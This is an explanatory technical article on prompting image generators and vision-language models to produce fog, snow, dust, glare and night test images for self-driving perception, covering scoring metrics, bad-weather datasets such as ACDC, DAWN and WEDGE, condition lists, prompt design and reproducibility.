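# Prompting vision-language models for rare weather and lighting to test self-driving perception

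## Why rare weather is missing from driving data, and what prompted test images are

A self-driving car's perception system is the software that identifies objects, lanes and free space from the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Developers train and test it mainly on recordings of real roads, and most of those recordings show clear weather. Dense fog, heavy snow, dust, flood water and a low sun shining into the lens all cause problems for cameras, but labelled pictures of them are scarce. Since about 2023, testers have tried to supply the missing pictures with generative models. They write a prompt, a short text describing the condition they want, and a model generates either a new scene or an altered version of a real road photograph. They then run the perception system on the pictures to see what it misses.

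### What a perception system outputs, and how testers score it

Most of this testing covers two tasks. In object detection, the system returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel.

A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps enough with a box that a human annotator drew. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the side, they share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. That detection would count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

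Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the system found. Padilla, Netto and da Silva give these standard definitions in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve.

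Suppose a foggy test set contains four cars and the detector returns four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and 0.75 when recall is 0.75. The AP for cars is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The last quarter of the curve adds nothing because the detector missed the fourth car. If the AP for pedestrians on the same images is 0.40, the mean over the two classes (mAP) is 0.54.

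Published AP figures are less comparable than they look. For the same 24 detections, Padilla and colleagues get an AP of 24.6% with one common way of smoothing the precision-recall curve and 26.8% with another. COCO, a large general benchmark, averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives a much stricter figure than AP at 0.5 alone. Its users also tend to use "AP" and "mAP" interchangeably, as *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) points out.

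For segmentation, Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite*, the scoring guide of a widely used dataset of German street scenes, uses intersection over union, IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN). TP counts the pixels of a class that the system labelled correctly, FP those it wrongly gave to the class, and FN those it missed. Suppose 600 pixels are road, and the system marks 550 pixels as road, 500 of them correctly. The IoU for road is 500 / (500 + 50 + 100) = 0.77. If a pedestrian covers 20 pixels and the system finds 10 of them, with no false ones, the IoU for pedestrians is 0.50. The mean over the two classes (mIoU) is 0.63. Because IoU is computed from pixel counts over the whole test set, large objects dominate it, a bias the guide describes. Fog hides distant pedestrians first, but one pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh ten distant ones in the score.

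### How little bad weather the data hold

The European project DENSE set out to record bad weather. Its test car drove 10,000 km in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019 and recorded 1.4 million frames, according to *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019). Yet *Time to Shine* (Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll) reports that only 2.3% of those frames were recorded in fog and 1.6% in rain. At ten frames a second, that is roughly 54 minutes of fog and 37 minutes of rain in 39 hours of recording.

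Datasets whose makers did not chase the weather have less still. Rothmeier and colleagues tallied the share of images by condition, in percent:

| Dataset | Fog | Rain | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI and Cityscapes (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| nuScenes | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 80.6 |
| BDD100K | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 82.8 |
| DENSE (labelled part) | 14.7 | 2.1 | 35.9 | 47.2 |

The DENSE row shows a larger share of rare weather than the raw recording because the team aimed for a balance of scene types when choosing frames to label. Even the low figures probably overstate how much severe weather the data contains, since a "rain" tag covers drizzle as well as a cloudburst. Rothmeier and colleagues left BDD100K's fog images out of their tests because the fog was so thin that the images looked like clear weather.

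The shortage is partly due to climate. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog is present during 0.01% of typical driving in North America. They also found that extreme conditions occur only locally and change very quickly, so a team that hears of a fog bank may arrive after it has gone. A fog chamber produces fog on demand, and DENSE used one for 1,500 further samples, but a chamber lacks the streets and traffic of a city.

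Tornadoes, sandstorms and floods are even rarer and more local, and sending a driver into one to collect images is hard to justify. Waymo (2026), whose cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, describes such events as "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality".

Glare from low sun is fairly common, but it depends on the hour, the season and the direction of travel, and a burst at a tunnel exit lasts only a second or two. Bijelic and colleagues labelled every hundredth frame, or one every ten seconds, so most such bursts would fall between labelled frames. The tally above has no column for glare. That omission matters because in July 2026 the US road-safety regulator was examining nine crashes of Teslas on "Full Self-Driving" in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

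Images of rare weather are also hard to label, because human annotators cannot see through a snowstorm either. Standard label sets also leave out some things that matter. The 19 classes used for evaluation in Cityscapes include road, car and sky, but not standing water.

### The real yardsticks: ACDC and DAWN

Two datasets of real bad weather recur throughout this field. One is *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), which contains 4,006 Swiss driving images, about a thousand each in fog, rain, snow and at night. Sakaridis and colleagues built it because existing datasets had few such images. When they checked the 10,000 segmentation images of BDD100K by hand, they found 1,346 in any of these conditions and only 23 in fog.

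ACDC's strength is its annotation method. The team drove each route again in clear daytime weather and matched the two recordings by GPS. An annotator first labelled only what was unmistakable in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the original video to correct and complete the labels. Pixels whose labels changed between the two passes went into a separate mask of unreadable regions. The process took an average of 3.3 hours per image. Annotators can't use this method on a sandstorm photograph from the web because it has no matching clear-weather recording.

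HRNet, a segmentation network, reaches 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes, but the version trained on Cityscapes scored only 35.3% on ACDC and 20.6% on ACDC's night images. An older network, RefineNet, scored 43.7% on ACDC overall, so performance in clear weather was a poor guide to performance in bad weather. Some of HRNet's drop must come from the change of camera and country. The images themselves are mostly legible, since HRNet reached 75.0% once Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on ACDC.

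ACDC has limits as a benchmark. It covers each condition separately, so it has no fog or rain at night, and it includes only stretches where the condition was intense. It also has no dust or flooding.

Kenk and Hassaballah (2020) built *DAWN*, which took less work to collect and does cover sandstorms. They searched Google and Bing with words such as "foggy", "sleet rain", "duststorm" and "hazardous weather", had people filter the results, and ended with 1,000 images in four groups: fog, snow, rain and sand. The images have 7,845 boxes, of which 82% are cars. Motorcycles and bicycles together make up 1.36%, or about 107 boxes over all four conditions, so an AP for cyclists in a sandstorm would be based on a handful of examples. Photographs that people upload and caption as hazardous weather are also likely to be more dramatic than what a car's camera records in ordinary bad weather.

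### Older ways of making bad weather

Well before text prompts, engineers tried to add weather to clear images. The simplest tools are rule-based filters, such as those in the software libraries imgaug and albumentations, which add random noise for precipitation, change the brightness for fog, and darken the tone curve for night. These filters are fast, need only the photograph, and leave every object in place. But they don't account for what is in the scene. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, note that such filters cannot produce reflections on wet roads or make snow settle where it naturally would. When Rothmeier and colleagues painted snowflakes, rain streaks and droplets over training images, detection scores on real weather barely changed, though they concede that their test images may have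 shown few visible flakes or drops.

Physics-based methods model how light travels. For fog, the colour of a pixel becomes I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is the clear colour, A the colour of the fog and t = e^(−βd) the fraction of light that survives a distance d. The density β is about 3 divided by the visibility. At 50 m visibility, a car 25 m away keeps about 22% of its own colour, and the rest comes from the fog. The tester can set the density exactly but needs to know the distance to every pixel. Rain takes more work because a renderer has to simulate the drops and project each streak into the image. *A-BDD* (2024), by Assion and colleagues, adds rain, fog, overcast skies and sun glare with shadows to BDD100K images at five intensities and keeps the original labels. The paper lists effects that earlier renderers left out, including puddles, drops on the lens and halos around lamps. Its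 own method is limited to daytime images because the results would probably look wrong at night.

Image-translation networks learn from examples how to change the weather in an image. One network alters clear images until a second network can no longer distinguish them from real snowy ones. In CycleGAN, a common variant, the two sets of images need not show the same places. The results can include wet reflections and headlight glow that nobody programmed. However, the method needs a good supply of real images of the target weather, which is missing for tornadoes. According to *A-BDD*, common versions also offer no control over intensity, and somebody must check that the translation preserves the objects in the image.

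Game-engine simulators such as CARLA build the whole street in 3D. The tester sets the sun angle and the rain, and the simulator generates exact labels automatically because it stores the position of every object. But the scenes take a great deal of modelling work and don't look like real camera images, so a detector may fail on a rendered street for reasons unrelated to the rain. *A-BDD* acknowledges that in safety work it remains hard to argue that simulated images reflect the real distribution.

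### How a text prompt becomes a picture

Most recent text-to-image systems use diffusion, which *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) describes as a learned process of removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to captioned images, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing remains visible. Over many millions of images, a neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. The caption helps the network interpret unclear shapes. If it mentions snow, for example, a pale smear along the kerb is more likely to be a snowbank than a wall.

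To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats, usually a few dozen times. Early rounds set the large shapes, such as the horizon and the road, and later rounds add texture. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers that the network uses in every round, and a guidance setting controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. The same prompt produces a different image if the starting noise is different.

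This is whole-scene generation, which does not start from a real photograph. In instruction editing, the model receives a real road image and a command such as "add heavy snow". The hope is that the original annotations remain correct after the edit, which is called label preservation. Companies do not always disclose how their generators work. Rothmeier and colleagues could only infer that Midjourney, the commercial generator they used, relies on some form of diffusion.

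The model is useful for rare weather because it has learned from far more than driving data. It has seen tornadoes in some photographs and suburban streets in others, and it can generate the two together. Waymo uses this ability in its World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, in which engineers change the weather with a language prompt and get matching camera and lidar output. Its demonstrations include a tornado, a raging fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, but no measurement of how closely a generated tornado resembles a real one. The denoising process doesn't enforce the laws of optics or the correct number of cars, so the output looks the way pictures with similar captions tend to look.

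### Four jobs for a vision-language model

A vision-language model links images and text. The term covers both generators, such as Midjourney, which create images from text, and readers, which describe, match or assess images. Testers use these models and related text-only models in four ways.

An image generator can draw the test images, and a plain language model is enough to write the prompts. Rothmeier and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 scene descriptions for each type of weather, then passed them to Midjourney. A vision-language model can also search a company's driving logs for real examples. This search should come before any generation, because a real image of glare is better than a generated one. CLIP, an early OpenAI model, makes such searches possible because it learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and captions similar numerical representations. A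 typed phrase can therefore retrieve frames that match it.

The last job is to judge the edited images. Ruck and colleagues showed three vision-language models the original photograph and its edited version, and each model accepted or rejected the edit based on whether it was realistic and faithful. Two of the three models came from OpenAI and Google, which had also made two of the generators being judged. This overlap didn't necessarily bias the results, but anyone who builds such a pipeline should record which model did which job.

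### Testing is a different use from training

Much of the published work on synthetic weather is about training, and its results do not transfer directly to testing. Rothmeier and colleagues added generated fog images to the training data of the Faster R-CNN detector, and its average precision (AP) on real fog rose from 0.492 to 0.532. The generated images contained deformed cars and cars driving the wrong way. These flaws were tolerable in training because the detector was tested on real images and still improved.

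When generated images are used for testing, no later step checks whether the images themselves are accurate. If the generator draws a misshapen car and the detector ignores it, the test counts a dangerous miss. If the generator makes the fog too thin, the score may overstate how well the detector handles fog. Generated training and test images also need to be kept separate, because a detector trained on one generator's fog may learn that generator's quirks and then do better on test images from the same source than on a real motorway.

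Testing needs fewer images than training. Bijelic and colleagues had a thousand labelled frames each of dense fog and light fog. They judged these too few to train on, so they trained only on clear-weather data and kept the bad-weather data for validation.

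## Choosing the conditions and writing the prompts

A tester can request any weather in a text prompt, so they need a list of conditions before writing prompts. The natural source is the vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions, including weather and lighting, in which its maker intends it to drive itself.

### From the operational design domain to a list

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) is the international standard for describing such a domain. It divides the domain into scenery, environmental conditions and moving things such as traffic. Environmental conditions have separate entries for temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates and illumination.

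Much of this structure comes from a British specification, PAS 1883, which also contains usable numbers. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew that version in March 2025, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. The older text is still a good starting point for a condition list. These are the grades that Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out or suggested:

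| Attribute | Grades |
|---|---|
| Rain | light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | light if visibility exceeds 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Mist and fog | optical range in metres, the distance at which 5% of a light beam remains |
| Other particles | sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash, marine particles (no grades) |
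| Light | day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, "low-ambient" between; also sun height and direction, cloud cover, artificial light |
| Road surface | wet, standing water, flooded, icy, snow-covered, mirage, contaminated by mud, leaves or oil |

The taxonomy lists the road surface under scenery, so a tester who copies only the weather entries will leave out floods. It has no entry for the state of the windscreen. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), a dataset of about 504,000 labelled images, has separate labels for road spray, water on the windscreen and snow on the windscreen. All three can block a camera's view after the rain or snow has stopped.

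Khastgir's annex includes an example, the Capri project's trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Capri allowed rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow and shallow standing water, and it ruled out ice and flooding. But "heavy" rain runs from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, so an image prompted as "heavy rain" could fall on either side of Capri's limit. If the detector then misses a pedestrian, the tester can't tell whether it failed in weather it was supposed to handle or in weather that should have stopped the vehicle. A safer list states the limit itself and includes one condition just inside it and one just outside.

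ISO calls for tests outside the domain, to guard against people using the system where it was not designed to work. It also requires comparing the whole test set with the domain to see what the tests cover. A program can do part of that comparison if the list of conditions is machine-readable. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the ISO taxonomy as a file in Pkl, Apple's configuration language. In their example, a lane speed of 31 stops the program with an error because the limit is 30. A similar rule could reject any rain condition that lacks a figure in mm/h. Pkl keeps no version history, so the file should go into a version-control system along with the prompts.

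### Combining conditions without an explosion

Suppose the list has six weather types (fog, rain, snow, dust, smoke, sleet), four light levels (day, low sun, dusk, night), three road surfaces (dry, wet, snow-covered) and three severities (light, moderate, heavy). That makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations. With 50 images for each, there are 10,800 images to generate and check.

Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, requires only that every pair of values occur together in at least one test. It relies on the assumption that most failures need only one or two factors. Here there are 93 pairs, and each test covers six. At least 24 tests are necessary because each of the 6 × 4 pairs of weather and light needs its own test. The following rule covers all 93 pairs in 24 tests. The weather types are numbered i = 0 to 5 and the light levels j = 0 to 3, in the order above. Each test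 then gets surface number (i + j) mod 3 and severity number (i + 2j) mod 3, where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3.

Some of the resulting tests make no sense, such as heavy rain on a dry road. *Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) sets out the constraints that heavy rain typically needs cloud and makes the road wetter, and that dense fog or thick cloud reduces the light. Deleting an impossible test would also delete the useful pairs of values in it, so it is better to change one value and check that every possible pair still occurs somewhere. The grid below differs from the rule in five cells. Rain no longer falls on a dry road, dust blows only over a dry road, and heavy fog has moved from low sun to night.

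| | Day | Low sun | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | dry, light | wet, light | snow-covered, moderate | dry, heavy |
| Rain | wet, moderate | snow-covered, light | wet, heavy | wet, moderate |
| Snow | snow-covered, heavy | dry, moderate | wet, light | snow-covered, heavy |
| Dust | dry, light | dry, heavy | dry, moderate | dry, light |
| Smoke | wet, moderate | snow-covered, light | dry, heavy | wet, moderate |
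| Sleet | snow-covered, heavy | dry, moderate | wet, light | snow-covered, heavy |

The set keeps all 90 remaining pairs and, at 50 images each, has 1,200 images. It leaves out clear weather because real photographs taken in clear weather provide that baseline.

The reduced grid omits some combinations of three values. Rain at night, for example, appears only at moderate severity, so anyone worried about a downpour on an unlit road has to add that test by hand. Covering every such combination would take 72 tests. The grid also makes failures hard to explain. If the detector does worse in fog at night than in fog by day, the cause could be the darkness or the heavier fog in the night test. Measuring the effect of severity requires a separate series in which only severity changes.

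### Searching the logs first

Some of these conditions may already be in the company's recordings, which a tester can search with CLIP. A program first computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each frame and stores it. When the tester types a phrase like "low sun glare on a wet motorway", the program computes an embedding for the phrase and ranks the frames by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. Each further query takes very little computation. The search returns a "best match" even when the recordings contain no glare, so a person has to check the top results.

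The other approach is to ask a reader model a yes-or-no question about each frame. *ContextVLM*, by Sural, Naren and Rajkumar, tested this with 24 questions about weather, light, road type and traffic. Their dataset, DrivingContexts, includes 1,467 hand-labelled images from existing datasets, the web and their own drives around Pittsburgh. Without extra training, a small model, ViLT, answered 93% of the questions correctly, with 84% precision and 91% recall. LLaVA, a much larger model, did slightly worse.

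Together, these figures imply that ViLT answered "yes" to about 6% of the questions whose true answer was "no", which produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose a log has a million frames, 1,000 of which show a dust storm. At those rates, the model would find about 910 of them and wrongly flag about 64,000 other frames. Ranking the frames by confidence and reviewing them from the top is therefore more practical than accepting every "yes".

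Accuracy was also uneven across conditions. On 1,000 rainy frames from daytime and dusk, ViLT answered "Is this during daytime?" correctly only 41% of the time. On rainy and snowy night frames, it answered the rain question correctly 69% of the time and the snow question 76%. Both models are old and small by current standards, and newer ones should do better, but part of the trouble is that the daytime question has no clear answer at dusk. The 24 questions also cover dust storms but not glare or standing water.

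It helps to tell the model what counts as evidence for each label. The labelling prompt in *WorldUAV* (2026), a project on drone images, defines "sunny" by evident sunlight, well-defined shadows and a fairly bright sky. But it allows only one weather type per image and counts a wet road as a sign of rain. A driving tester who copied it would label a wet road under a clear sky "rainy", and so lose track of one of the worst conditions for glare. Questions about the sky, the road surface and the light should be separate.

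On a laptop graphics card, ViLT took 39 milliseconds per question and LLaVA took 1.8 seconds. At those speeds, asking one question about each of a million frames would take about 11 hours with ViLT and about 20 days with LLaVA. A tester could save time by first ranking the frames with an embedding search, then asking the questions only about the highest-ranked ones.

### Five ways to write a prompt

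The tester has to write prompts for conditions that the logs don't contain. Two projects provide real examples. *WeatherDG* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generated whole scenes with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to train segmentation networks. *SEAL* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to edit photographs from cars and roadside cameras. The caption and the negative prompt in this table are invented examples.

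| Style | Example | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "A photo of motorcycle, rainy, daytime" | object, weather, time of day | severity, viewpoint, street, other traffic |
| Written by a language model | "streetlights casting a warm glow in the late morning rain" | details of weather and light | where objects stand; whether the details fit the condition list |
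| Caption plus condition | "Two cyclists beside a parked van, city street, dense fog" | the main contents of a real scene | positions, sizes, anything the caption omits |
| System and user instructions | "Reduce road marking visibility with partial snow coverage on the roadway" | separate visual effects | the amount of each effect |
| Negative prompt | "aerial view, illustration, film still" | what to steer away from | everything else |

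With a fixed template, two prompts can differ only in the weather word. WEDGE, a set of weather images generated with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, also used one. But the generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out from its general training. Given only "A photo of" and a class name, plain Stable Diffusion produced cars seen from above and, for "rider", a surfer at sea. To counter this, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on patches of a single Cityscapes photograph. Even then, the template above produced a motorcycle on a slightly shiny road with little else in the scene.

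Qian and colleagues had a chain of three language models write the prompts. The first picks an object, favouring classes that are rare in bad-weather data. If riders made up 2% of the labelled objects and cars 60%, it would pick riders 30 times as often as cars. The second adds a weather type and a time of day, in equal shares, and the third writes the description. They had first tried to get all this from one model with one instruction, but the prompts often ignored the sampling plan or lacked detail. A segmentation network trained on the images scored 50.8% mIoU on real scenes without the chain, and 51.5%, 52.1% and 53.3% as they added the three steps in turn.

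That gain is modest, and it comes from training. In a test, detailed descriptions can do harm. The phrase about streetlights elaborated on "daytime", but lamps glowing in the late morning are a lighting condition that was not on the list. A tester can avoid this by letting the language model vary the street and the traffic while a program inserts the condition words from the list unchanged.

One way to write the prompts is to have a reader model caption a real photograph and a program append the weather condition. The prompts then describe traffic like that in the logs rather than streets invented by a language model. The captions need cleaning, because a phrase like "sunny afternoon" would contradict an appended condition such as fog. A phrase like "a busy crossing" also leaves the number of pedestrians unspecified.

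SEAL's prompts are much longer. A system message gives GPT-4o the role of an image transformation specialist, and a user message lists eight changes and eight technical specifications. This lets the tester control many separate effects, but the snow prompt combines them all in one image, including falling flakes, a partly covered road, snow around the lens and glare from lights. If a detector fails on that image, the tester can't tell which effect caused the failure. The fog prompt includes an instruction to keep vehicles, pedestrians, roads and signs intact, which the snow prompt lacks. The fog prompt also ends by calling its output "realistic snowy driving scenarios", presumably a leftover from copying. GPT-4o may well have ignored that phrase, but long prompts need proofreading like other test code.

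A negative prompt lists what should not appear in the image. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion and similar models predict the noise twice, once with the prompt (p) and once with the negative prompt (n). The program then combines the predictions as n + w(p − n), where w is the guidance strength. When w is above 1, this moves the image towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt, which makes unwanted content less likely but doesn't rule it out. Stock negative prompts often include words like "blurry", "dark" or "low contrast", which also describe fog and night, so a tester should remove them. Many general multimodal models have no separate field for a negative prompt, so the exclusions have to go into the instructions.

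### Why "heavy" fixes no physical quantity

Khastgir's band for heavy rain covers more than a sixfold range of intensity. Authorities also define heavy rain differently. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) gives thresholds of 7.6 mm/h in one data service and 7 mm/h at the Finnish Meteorological Institute. Labels without any grade are even less specific. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) uses the heading "rainy" for test-track images recorded at a controlled 64 mm/h, which is violent rain on Khastgir's scale.

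An image generator doesn't use any of these scales. It learned "heavy" from photo captions whose writers hadn't measured the rain and may have been describing a storm, a traffic jam in drizzle or a dramatic sky. Replacing the word with "30 mm/h" probably won't help much because few captions contain such figures.

Visible effects are a better way to turn a listed condition into a prompt. Weather observers have long used them to estimate how hard it is raining. In moderate rain, individual drops are hard to make out, and spray hovers just above the pavement. In heavy rain, the water seems to fall in sheets, and the spray rises several inches. The tester can describe these effects in the prompt and record the target range in mm/h in the condition list.

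Fog can be specified more directly, and SEAL's fog prompt specifies visibility of about 30 to 50 metres. That range is still wide. A car 25 metres away keeps 22% of its own colour when visibility is 50 metres, but only 8% when it is 30 metres. The visibility in the finished image has to be measured to check that it matches the prompt.

### Why lighting is harder to specify than fog

Uniform fog can largely be described by one number, its optical range, but lighting comes from several sources, each with a direction. Open Simulation Interface's *EnvironmentalConditions::AmbientIllumination Class Reference* defines ambient light as everything the vehicle does not emit itself, including light from the sun, moon, street lamps and other cars. This excludes the vehicle's own headlights, but at night snow and fog scatter their light back at the camera as a bright veil. A prompt for "night" leaves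 all of these details to the generator. Lux levels don't specify them either. A lit city street at midnight might measure 10 lux, which Khastgir's limits place in the same band between day and night as dusk.

Low sun is hard to specify in a prompt because the danger depends on geometry. The sun has to be a few degrees above the horizon and close to the direction in which the camera points. A wet road makes the glare stronger, and a cloud removes it. Exposure and the lens then determine how much of the image washes out, but a generator doesn't have this information for the camera under test. The shadows also have to match the sun's position. If the tester edits a midday photograph by adding a bright disc near the horizon, the original shadows will still fall in the wrong direction.

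A usable prompt for glare therefore has to specify where the sun is in the frame, how high it is, whether the road reflects it, and which way the shadows fall. A prompt for night should specify whether street lamps and the vehicle's own headlights are on, and whether oncoming headlights point at the camera. The condition list should include these details too, because "low sun" alone is as vague as "heavy".

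### What to log so that a set can be regenerated

Driving and flight simulators offer a good model for record-keeping. *CosFly* (2026), a drone simulator, stores six numbers with each frame: cloudiness, precipitation, fog density, fog distance, and the sun's height and compass direction. It also accepts a seed for the weather. When the weather feature is off, it writes no weather record. A test set should include a record for every frame, since a missing one could mean either clear weather or a logging error.

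Prompted images have no such physical settings, so the record has to include whatever determined the output: the exact model version, the full text of every prompt with its placeholders filled in, the seed that fixes the starting noise, the number of denoising rounds, the guidance strength, the image size and, for an edit, the identity of the source photograph. Each image should point to its entry in a particular version of the condition list. The record should also include failed attempts, because the acceptance rate depends on them.

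These settings should reproduce an image almost exactly when the tester runs an open model on their own machines. They also make controlled comparisons easier, because changing only the severity phrase while keeping the seed often preserves much of the layout. A commercial service is less dependable because it may not accept a seed, and its provider can replace the model without changing its name, as OpenAI did several times with GPT-4o. In that case, the only safe way to preserve the test set is to save the image files themselves, with a checksum to detect later changes.

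## Generating whole scenes from text and labelling them by hand

The most direct way to use a finished prompt is to generate a whole scene from it. But the generator doesn't output the cars' locations, so somebody has to find and label each car.

### Building WEDGE from one template

This approach began with *WEDGE* (Marathe, Ramanan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 3,360 images generated with DALL-E 2. That model is now several generations behind OpenAI's current image model, GPT-Image-2.5.

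Every prompt followed the template "{Objects} on {scenes} when {weather}". The objects were cars, trucks, a bus or people crossing, and the scenes were a highway, a road, a traffic jam or an expressway. Ten of the 16 conditions were types of weather: fog, rain, snow, dust, wind, cloud, sun, lightning, tornado and hurricane. The other six were day, night and the four seasons.

Four objects and four scenes give 16 prompts per condition. Marathe and colleagues drew from these at random until they had 210 images for each condition, or about 13 per prompt. The conditions overlap, since a snowy road could count as "winter" or as "snowing". The team trained ten image classifiers to name the condition, and the best was right on 53.87% of held-out images. That is far above the 6.25% expected by chance, but low enough to suggest that the 16 labels don't describe 16 distinct conditions.

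The team then checked the images by hand for errors and mismatches with the prompt, and drew 16,513 boxes around the vehicles and people, about five per image. The screening can't have been strict, because the finished set still contains cartoons and alien creatures.

### What happened when a detector trained on it

Marathe and colleagues started with a Faster R-CNN detector (ResNet-50 backbone) already trained on COCO, whose photographs mostly show clear weather. They tested it on all 1,000 real images in DAWN, fine-tuned it on WEDGE, and tested it again.

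| Class | AP before | AP after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 69.13 | 68.09 | −1.04 |
| Person | 70.31 | 54.29 | −16.02 |
| Bus | 38.64 | 27.48 | −11.16 |
| Truck | 30.54 | 35.02 | +4.48 |
| Motorcycle | 52.17 | 0.00 | −52.17 |
| Bicycle | 30.56 | 0.00 | −30.56 |
| Mean (mAP) | 48.55 | 30.81 | −17.74 |

The abstract mentions the gain for trucks but not the fall in mAP. Motorcycles and bicycles account for 13.8 of the 17.7 points lost. The prompts included neither class, and the detector apparently lost its ability to detect them during fine-tuning, so this part of the loss is weak evidence about the quality of the pictures. Over the four classes in the prompts, mean AP fell from 52.15 to 46.22.

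Marathe and colleagues attribute this to DALL-E 2 drawing trucks well but people badly, which trained the detector on the wrong appearance for people. Two smaller detectors showed the same pattern, with truck AP rising by 7 and 9 points and person AP falling by 21 and 11.

The results by weather fit this explanation less well. With the ResNet-50 detector, person AP fell by about 24 points in real snow and 25 in fog, but rose slightly in rain, from 70.10 to 71.46. If badly drawn people were the whole cause, the rain score should have dropped too, as it did for the smaller detectors. Some of these figures rest on few examples, so the difference may be noise. The truck gain was 6 to 8 points in rain, snow and fog but only 0.25 in dust, which is the condition of the four for which a tester is least likely to have real images.

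### The catalogue of defects

The rarest conditions produced the worst images. Some tornado pictures showed a believable funnel in the distance under a dark sky, but in others the funnel sat directly on top of a car, as in a cartoon. Many hurricanes looked unreal. "Dusty" sometimes produced Martian scenery with alien creatures crossing the road. Marathe and colleagues suspect that DALL-E 2 had seen few realistic photographs of such conditions. Ordinary words also added unrequested details, such as cherry blossom for "spring".

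Some objects also had missing parts or had merged with each other. Shadows were inconsistent, and distant objects often lacked the features that distinguish one class from another. People were the hardest to generate, although they were the second most common class in the set. Marathe and colleagues suggest that the missing parts might help a detector learn to detect partly hidden objects, but that benefit would apply only when the images are used for training.

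Marathe and colleagues also argue that the images are reasonably close to real ones, based on six measures of similarity between WEDGE and DAWN pictures. This is weak evidence because several of the measures compare images pixel by pixel, which means little when the images show different streets, and none would detect a tornado in an impossible place.

The defects matter less when the only label is the weather, which comes from the prompt and needs no hand labelling. *t-RAIN* (Marathe and Prabhu, 2023) added WEDGE images to a small set of real DAWN images to train ten weather classifiers. Average accuracy on real images rose by 2.1 points. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on a test set weighted towards fog and fell by 0.8 points on one weighted towards rain.

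### The Midjourney study

Rothmeier and colleagues used a better generator and selected images far more strictly. They chose Midjourney versions 5 and 5.1 because Stable Diffusion's bad-weather images were much worse at the time. They ran each ChatGPT-written prompt up to eight times and got four images each time. From about 18,000 images they kept 1,538, or 8.5%, split about evenly between fog, rain and snow. They then drew boxes around 13,279 cars and left pedestrians, buses and everything else unlabelled.

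They trained four detectors on sets of 1,024 images. Half of each set was real clear-weather images, and the other half was either generated bad-weather images or additional clear-weather images. For Faster R-CNN, the generated fog raised AP on real fog by 8.1% in relative terms. Generated snow raised AP on real snow from 0.537 to 0.561. Generated rain made almost no difference, perhaps because many of the "rainy" test images looked like clear weather. On a harsher test set with many photographs from Flickr, the gains were larger, at 13.9% in fog and 8.2% in snow.

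Whether the generated weather caused the gains is less clear. Training on generated fog or rain raised the snow score to 0.555 and 0.556 respectively, nearly as much as training on generated snow did. Most of the snow gain therefore came from something the three sets share, possibly a wider range of streets. The fog gain does look specific to fog, since generated snow and rain barely changed the fog score.

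Two of the other detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, scored higher on fog before this training than after it, whichever generated set they trained on. Rothmeier and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because COCO, which supplied the original training images, is so much larger than their set. But a team that already has a working detector needs this comparison to decide whether to train it on generated images. Faster R-CNN's scores on fog and snow rose as the generated share of its training images grew to 80%, then dropped sharply when the share reached 100%.

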